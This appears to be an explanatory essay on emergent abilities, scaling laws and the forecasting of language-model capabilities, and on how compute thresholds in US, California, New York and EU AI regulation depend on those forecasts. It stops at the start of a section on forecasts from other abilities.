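# Emergence and predictability in arguments about dangerous AI capabilities

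## What emergence and predictability mean for language models

An emergent ability of a language model is one that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict. Researchers began using the term this way around 2022. It soon entered arguments about AI safety because some abilities, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, could enable severe harm. If such abilities can appear without warning as developers build larger models, governments and companies may have to take precautions before anyone has seen the danger. With forecasts, they could take narrower precautions and wait longer to take them. People who dispute whether these abilities are predictable disagree about the evidence, but they also use "emergent" and "unpredictable" to mean several different things.

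### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are initially random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Programmers choose the network's structure and the learning algorithm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they do not enter facts or grammar rules by hand, though the finished model has learned many of both. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs, such as correct solutions to science problems or working code.

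Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the arithmetic. If the model assigned probability p to the token that came next, its surprisal at that token is −log₂ p, in bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one eighth costs 3 bits, and certainty costs nothing. The loss on a text of T tokens is the average:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

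Some developers report perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale. An average surprisal of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more on training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that it follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the basic scaling law as

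L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute (or size, or data), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. The exponent α is usually small. With α at 0.05, to take a round number, ten times the compute removes only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. But the relation is steady. On a graph with logarithmic axes the loss above the floor is a straight line, so a developer can train a few small models, fit the line and extend it to a model that does not exist yet. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They remain fits to particular circumstances, and a change of method can change the slope.

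A forecast of loss is still a long way from a forecast of downstream performance, the score on a particular task. Loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in a hundred thousand calls for long addition, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at addition and the average would hardly move. A task score also has its own relation to loss, which somebody has to discover separately. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe that relation with a simple formula:

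score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score a guesser would get, E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear, and A is the steepness of the rise after that. (This A is different from the A in the scaling law.) For any model whose loss is still above E, the formula gives B. A researcher who has only such models sees the same chance scores whether E is slightly below their losses or far below them. Once some models have a loss below E, the rise is visible and extrapolation works well.

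In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses for its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

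Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki with his own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, then lists its drawbacks as a basis for limits. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. A model with lower loss can even score lower on capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) and a lower capability score (137 against 149), according to a table from the same article given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz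 points out, so a perfect forecast of loss would have missed most of the capability its models gained in that time.

### Two senses of "emergent"

The usual reference for emergence in language models is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It counts an ability as emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and adds that extrapolation from the smaller models therefore could not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it. The standard example is three-digit addition, for which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

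CSET observes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper depends on both. Read literally, the definition would cover an ability that improved a little with each larger model, much as a professional basketball player gradually develops skills they lacked at age five. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes suddenness in its definition of emergence, which is how most people now understand the word.

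Wei and colleagues qualified their findings in two ways that later arguments often leave out. First, they measured the loss on the correct answers for six of their emergent tasks and found that it was already improving in small models that still scored at chance. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford went much further in 2023, when they argued that the jumps are an effect of how researchers score the tasks. Second, the scale at which an ability emerges depends on the family of models and the methods used to build them, and it can shift as methods improve. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which two larger models, GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion, did not. Better data or differences in design may explain this.

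An older sense of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a whole whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. The behaviour of an ant colony and market prices are emergent in this sense, and so is every ability of a neural network, since abilities come from training rather than from an engineer's design. Krakauer and colleagues stress that this kind of emergence need not be abrupt. Physicists call a liquid's pressure and total mass emergent because fluid dynamics can use them to describe the liquid without following single molecules, not because they appear suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues think that most of what language-model researchers call emergence would be better described as learning. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees and considers the models genuinely emergent systems, but he too thinks that the debates over metrics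 and loss thresholds miss what emergence is.

The two senses of emergence have different consequences for safety. An ability can be emergent in the older sense and still improve so steadily that anyone could extrapolate the trend. The fact that nobody programmed a skill into a model is therefore no evidence that nobody could have predicted it. Popular accounts conflate the two senses. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* broadcast whose narrator described AI systems as teaching themselves skills that no one expected them to have.

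### Four claims about unpredictability

Even in the 2022 sense, someone who calls dangerous capabilities unpredictable may mean any of four things:

- the ability appears abruptly as models grow;
- nobody could have forecast it before training;
- it goes unnoticed after training;
- it arrives earlier in calendar time than people expected.

Abruptness describes the shape of the curve when scores are plotted against scale. How sharp the curve looks depends partly on how many models researchers have to plot. In the addition example, the last model used about thirteen times as much training compute as the one before it. The score rose from 8 to 80 per cent between those two models, and two points are not enough to tell whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

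Whether someone could have forecast an ability depends on their information and methods, and on how far ahead they were forecasting. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that specific capabilities are hard to forecast, and later that year Wei and colleagues described a case in which experts guessed wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's design might be the cause and proposed a different one. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the proposed change, and PaLM beat chance. Forecasting methods have since improved. Snell and colleagues found that by training small models further on a task, they could sometimes tell whether a model with four times the compute would manage it.

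A finished model can also have an ability that no one has noticed. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to work step by step. This instruction can make a model much better at mathematics with no further training, so tests that leave it out understate what the model can do. Tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Testing can also be slow. The RAND Corporation ran an experiment in which groups of researchers devised biological weapons plans, some with access to a language model and some without. It found no sign that the model helped, but designing and running trials of this sort on GPT-4 took almost a year from the model's release.

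Surprise about when a capability arrives is a separate kind, because the date depends on how fast developers add compute and improve their methods as well as on what a given amount of training achieves. In a forecasting competition in 2021, researchers badly underestimated how language models would score on certain tasks a year later. The pace of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on that scale grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried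 that the change in slope is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI measures loss on a small sample of text.

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a company plans five models, A to E, that all understand contracts well but can take in 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 pages of text respectively. The company tests them on 100-page contracts, with questions that require comparing the first page with the last. Models A to D score at chance and model E scores 90 per cent. The ability appears suddenly on a graph, yet anyone who had seen the plan could have predicted before training began that model E would be the first to have it. The same five models also get steadily better at writing fraudulent letters in Portuguese, which could fool 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of readers. This improvement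 is gradual, but the company tests only in English and doesn't learn of it until the police report it. And if the company had expected to train one model a year, but cheaper chips let it finish all five in two years, model E would arrive three years early even if every model performed exactly as predicted.

### The timeline of a model and three kinds of rule

These differences matter because rules apply at different points in a model's life. During planning, the developer chooses the model's size, data and compute. The developer then trains the model in two stages and can save and test unfinished versions along the way. Once the model is finished, the company's staff use it internally while outsiders have no access. Finally, the company may release it to customers or the public.

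A model used only inside the company that built it could speed up the company's research, or cause harm, before any customer sees it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's loss figures of December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses another unreleased system, Model 2, which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 54.8 per cent.

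A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under extra rules. It can be applied at the planning stage because a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. Whoever sets the threshold must know in advance roughly how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and must expect that amount to stay the same while the rule is in force. PaLM's 14 tasks are one reason to doubt that it will. Another is a remark by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also reported by 机器之心, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

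Testing a model during training lets the developer catch a dangerous capability in time to stop training or add safeguards. This depends on the developer knowing which abilities to test for and how much the model can improve between tests.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a trained model for dangerous capabilities before release. It does not require extrapolation from smaller models, because the model already exists. However, evaluators must know which dangers to test for and how much more users will later be able to do with the model using better prompts and tools. An evaluation just before release may also be late, because the company's staff may already have been using the model for months.

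## The case that dangerous capabilities cannot be foreseen, and the compute thresholds built on it

In February 2022, a few months before Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models are predictable on average and unpredictable in detail. Loss falls smoothly with scale, and scores across many tasks tend to rise as it falls, but the score on any one task can jump. Users can also ask a model about anything, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody types the right question, and even a familiar question can produce an unexpected answer. Predictability on average attracts investment because a company can work out beforehand what a lower loss will cost and expect broad gains from it. The company therefore trains the model without knowing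 which specific capabilities it will have.

Ganguli and colleagues compare the contrast between loss and single tasks to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than particular days.

### Harmless jumps and a harmful skill

They give three examples of jumps. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between its two largest versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects on which guessing gives 25 per cent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60. When Google models wrote short programs, the share that worked rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

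These figures are weaker evidence of abruptness than they look. The Gopher results come from models that differ in size by a factor of more than forty, and the addition scores also come from models far apart in size, so the rise in between may have been gradual. The programming models are much closer in size, but the jump is only seven percentage points.

None of the three abilities is dangerous, either. Ganguli and colleagues call them "relatively anodyne" and infer that harmful ones may also emerge at scale and be hard to anticipate. The inference is reasonable because next-token training does not treat harmful skills differently from harmless ones, but the paper contains no example of a dangerous capability that emerged abruptly. The toxicity of the models' output, a harm the researchers did measure, rose smoothly with size.

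In their main experiment on a harmful ability, Ganguli and colleagues tested how well language models of different sizes could predict recidivism, meaning whether someone will commit another crime. They chose this task because they agreed with many people that no machine should do it. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and recorded who reoffended and what risk score each person had received from COMPAS, an algorithm built to predict reoffending. The researchers gave the models the same short descriptions of defendants that people with little or no experience of criminal justice had used to make predictions in an earlier study.

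Nobody had trained the models to predict reoffending, but their accuracy rose with size. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS. It was also biased. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.5 times as often as white ones when the description left out race, and 2.21 times as often when it included race. The figure for COMPAS was 1.92.

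The experiment is good evidence that a model can have a harmful skill its developers never looked for, but much weaker evidence that such skills appear suddenly. Accuracy improved as the models grew, and the bias rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, so a researcher who had thought to test small models on recidivism might well have seen where the trend was heading. The hard part was thinking of the test, as it was with AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could make it discuss any subject.

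### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

A year later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of reasoning to argue for new laws. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper's "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" is the claim that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release.

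Dangerous capabilities are hard to foresee for several reasons. Some abilities improve suddenly as models grow, and the paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Testers cannot try every task that a general model might be good at. A model can also improve after release, when customers fine-tune it on their own data, connect it to a search engine or find a better way to prompt it. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through theft, copying and open release, so a company that overlooks a dangerous ability may be unable to take it back.

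Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jumps are a product of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not. A finer measure might give earlier warning, but somebody has to choose it in advance, and different choices lead to different forecasts. For example, a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem could count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model made a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. This is an argument that forecasting is hard, not that it is impossible. Anderljung and colleagues themselves ask developers to predict a new model's capabilities from small-scale versions before they train it. Epoch AI's back-tests are one later attempt to find out how well such predictions work.

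Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, have to begin before anyone can test it. A rule that covered only models known to be dangerous would start too late, so Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. Regulators then need to recognise such a model from the plans for it, and Anderljung and colleagues found no rigorous way to do this. One simple option, they write, is to cover any general model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. That was probably more than anyone had used by then, and it would have cost roughly $100 million or more.

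They did not settle on this option. They point out that better algorithms will let developers get more from the same compute, and suggest that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. They also note that a company might openly release a model just below the threshold and someone else might train it past that point. An alternative would be to regulate any model likely to outperform the best models already shown to be safe. This has the advantage of following the evidence, but the regulator would have to judge which changes in data or algorithms make a new model riskier.

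### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of a simple compute threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They describe a chain of correlations in which more compute tends to mean lower loss, which tends to mean more capability, which tends to mean more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

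The arguments for using compute as the measure are mostly practical. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule, without changing the algorithm, gets a worse model. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because very large training runs are expensive. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a year. Heim and Koessler put the cost at around $70 million at 2024 prices.

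They want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the results should determine which safeguards stay in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter. It places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though nobody thinks every such platform is harmful.

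Capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests miss failures nobody has thought of, a reason for preferring compute that comes directly from the argument about unpredictability.

### How a filter can work without a forecast

The argument for using compute thresholds as a filter seems contradictory. Supporters justify the filter by saying that nobody can predict dangerous capabilities, but it works only if training compute predicts capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* combines both ideas in one passage, arguing that help with bioweapons may emerge in future models and that regulators should look for it in the models trained with the most compute.

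Much of the contradiction disappears because a compute threshold mainly has to be right about the models it exempts. The chance that a model below the threshold has a dangerous capability must be very small, but the chance for a model above it does not have to be large, because a false alarm leads only to some unneeded testing and paperwork. To justify exempting the models below the threshold, supporters need the general trend that models trained with much less compute tend to be less capable across the board. The rule covers every model above the threshold because particular abilities are unpredictable.

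This unpredictability also makes it hard to choose T. If a harmful ability can appear at a scale that nobody predicted, it might appear at 10²⁵ FLOP as easily as at 10²⁷, and researchers cannot tell which from the general trend. This is a central objection in the computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which cites Ganguli and colleagues, among others, as evidence that scaling laws are reliable for loss but murky for downstream performance. Hooker concludes, contrary to the argument made in 2023, that governments have no scientific basis for choosing 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or any other number because researchers cannot predict which abilities emerge at which scale. Legislators need precise forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, but researchers are worst at making these forecasts and often base them on fewer than 100 models. Hooker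 allows that some abilities are more predictable, such as code generation, which has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

Hooker is also a listed author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. This does not necessarily mean that Hooker's view changed, because the paper states that its authors do not all endorse every claim in it.

Supporters can answer the objection by relying on observation instead of a forecast. In 2023 a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was above the models then in use, and Anderljung and colleagues judged that none of those models appeared to be severely dangerous. The threshold therefore separated familiar models from a kind that nobody had seen. One weakness of this answer is that tests can miss things, as Anderljung and colleagues also say. A bigger one is that the observation goes out of date. If, for illustration, better methods halve the compute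 needed for a given level of capability every year, then what took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Experience with 10²⁵-FLOP models from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to a 10²⁵-FLOP model trained three years later.

Hooker has evidence that this drift is fast. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 to 77.15 per cent in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But these models are below the frontier, and the comparisons are by size, whereas the thresholds count operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. McCandlish's remark that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is more damaging, because no model had reached that threshold in 2023 and some of the best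 models now fall below it.

Heim and Koessler think that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to act as a first filter. If crossing a threshold only triggers further tests, this is a good reply to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, at least where the threshold flags a safe model. It doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which get no tests. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models may pose significant risks, but they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

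There are reasons to adjust the threshold in either direction. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more small developers cross a fixed line. Evidence that the models above the line are harmless is another reason to raise it. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a rule that examines perhaps the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index that includes tests for the risks in question. The EU also uses a relative measure for its poverty line, which it sets at 60 per cent of median income. Hooker's rule would adjust as models change and give regulators a steady amount of work. But because the index includes test scores, nobody could apply it in full to a model that hasn't been trained yet. The rule would also select the top-ranked models even in a year when every model was harmless.

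### Compute spent after training

A different gap concerns inference compute, the operations that a model performs when it is used. Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better when they can reason for longer before answering, and a limit on training compute leaves this out. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it could break the whole approach. Earlier studies suggest that ten times the inference often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, and Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

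effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The extra inference is four orders of magnitude, each equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, and 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model's training compute would still be a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

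The example assumes that the model can use all that extra computation. Ord notes that many techniques reach a point beyond which more inference adds nothing, though developers were quickly moving that point further out. Answers that use 10,000 times the computation are also far more expensive, so people would buy them only for a few important tasks. That expense offers little protection when the danger lies in a single task. Extra inference helps most where someone can check a solution objectively, as in much of programming, presumably including writing software attacks.

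If a threshold also counted inference compute, it would depend on how each customer uses a model, and regulators could no longer sort models into those that might be dangerous and those that could not be. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this would be more complicated and less clear. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a similar problem for thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute.

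### The thresholds in law

The United States had a federal compute threshold for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ operations. According to Hooker, one such model soon exceeded it sixfold but did not appear decidedly riskier than its predecessors. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148.

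California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses the same number. It covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. That advice is less sound now that so much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a state department must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. If McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, many new Claude models are below California's threshold, although a company that has trained even one model above it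 still counts as a frontier developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The original bill set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the act now also uses California's figure of $500 million in revenue to identify large developers. Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

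The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The count can include inference used to generate synthetic training data, but not inference used to answer customers. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

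One of the Act's recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. That is more than Heim and Koessler claim for compute. Article 51 is more cautious. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Designation can catch models that a compute threshold misses, but the Commission needs evidence of what a model can do, and the developer has usually finished training the model by the time that evidence exists.

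## The case that capabilities can be forecast

Much of the argument for compute thresholds rests on abilities that seemed to jump, such as GPT-3's three-digit addition. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. If the underlying improvement is smooth, researchers who measure the right thing in small models may be able to predict what a larger one will do. Others have since tried to make such forecasts and measured how far off they were.

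### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
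| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

A plot of the middle column shows mistakes falling steadily, but a plot of the last column for the same models shows an ability that is missing at first and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. If a model's loss on each token of the answer, measured with natural logarithms, falls as a power law, then the probability p of getting that token right, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. The chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly p^L, so longer answers give sharper curves. Small tests exaggerate this sharpness. The weakest model in the table completes about 6 tasks in 1,000, so on a test of 100 tasks it will score zero more than half the time.

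The 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models from the GPT-3 family. Performance improved smoothly with size when the score counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. When the all-or-nothing score was kept but many more problems were added, even the smallest models beat chance. The paper also examined the emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model rates the right option as most probable. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice score was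 replaced with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability. Networks trained to copy images became steadily more accurate as they grew, but their scores jumped when the researchers counted only copies with an error below a chosen cut-off.

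These experiments show that a sudden jump on a graph doesn't necessarily mean the model itself changed suddenly. Schaeffer suggested to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps set aside the concern about unpredictable models. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is more cautious, stating that the examples claimed so far are likely mirages but that language models may still have emergent abilities.

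### When only the whole task counts

Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not broken in, so a victim cares about the last column of the table, and the figures in that column do rise sharply.

The table also suggests a way to forecast success on the whole task from accuracy on each step. If three successive models get 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 of the steps right, a forecaster can guess that the next will get about 0.9 and calculate that its success on the whole task will rise from 11 to 35 per cent. This would be much harder to forecast from the whole-task scores of 0.6, 3 and 11 per cent alone. The calculation magnifies errors, though. If the forecast for p is 0.9 give or take 0.03, the forecast for the whole task runs from 25 to 48 per cent. The calculation also assumes that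 the steps are independent, which is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. If a model gets either all ten steps right or all ten wrong, depending on whether it has learned the method, then a p of 0.8 means that it completes 80 per cent of tasks rather than 11 per cent.

Knowing what to measure is a more serious difficulty. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete trains, jump height rises gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who knows that jump height matters and how high the hurdle is can predict when the athlete will clear it. For many real tasks, according to the post, nobody knows how to split the work into simpler, predictable parts until someone has done it.

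Some dangerous tasks have known steps. The UK's AI Security Institute runs simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must carry out a chain of attacks, and it records the average number of steps the agent completes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole chain on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. This looks like a jump, though the average number of steps might show that earlier models had been getting closer. The institute did not give that average for Mythos Preview.

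Finer metrics do not always remove the jump, either. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei shows that even the loss has a sharp kink on one task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. Snell and colleagues still saw emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they scored the models by probability instead of accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained from different random starting points can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without. In that case, someone who knew the complete training plan could predict only the odds of getting the ability. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li said that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because the Stanford paper does not explain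 which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later studied why forecasts of multiple-choice scores remained poor. They examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks, one question at a time. On a set of hard science questions, the probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they compared that probability with the probabilities of the wrong options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40 per cent.

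A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the right answer's probability from 1 to 2 per cent, but raises one wrong option from 0.5 to 3 per cent. It now picks the wrong option, despite the improvement on the right one. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not restore the link between score and compute. A smooth curve can therefore be hard to predict, and a forecaster has to model the wrong options too.

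### Forecasts from compute

Wei also wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measurements could predict all-or-nothing scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) provided early evidence about forecasting the scores themselves. The researchers collected results for 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. They used scaling laws to estimate each model's loss, then calculated how much compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach that loss. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against this compute and tested the method by predicting the strongest models' scores using only the weaker models' results.

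Predictions of overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, had a mean error of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew across larger increases. Scores on single tasks were less predictable. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10 per cent, but some had far larger ones, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

Many of these misses cancel out in an average because a task that improves early can offset one that improves late. This is a problem for safety because a dangerous capability is more like a single task than an average. Epoch's method also needs some initial progress, because scores near the bottom do not show where the rise will begin.

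### Forecasts from other abilities

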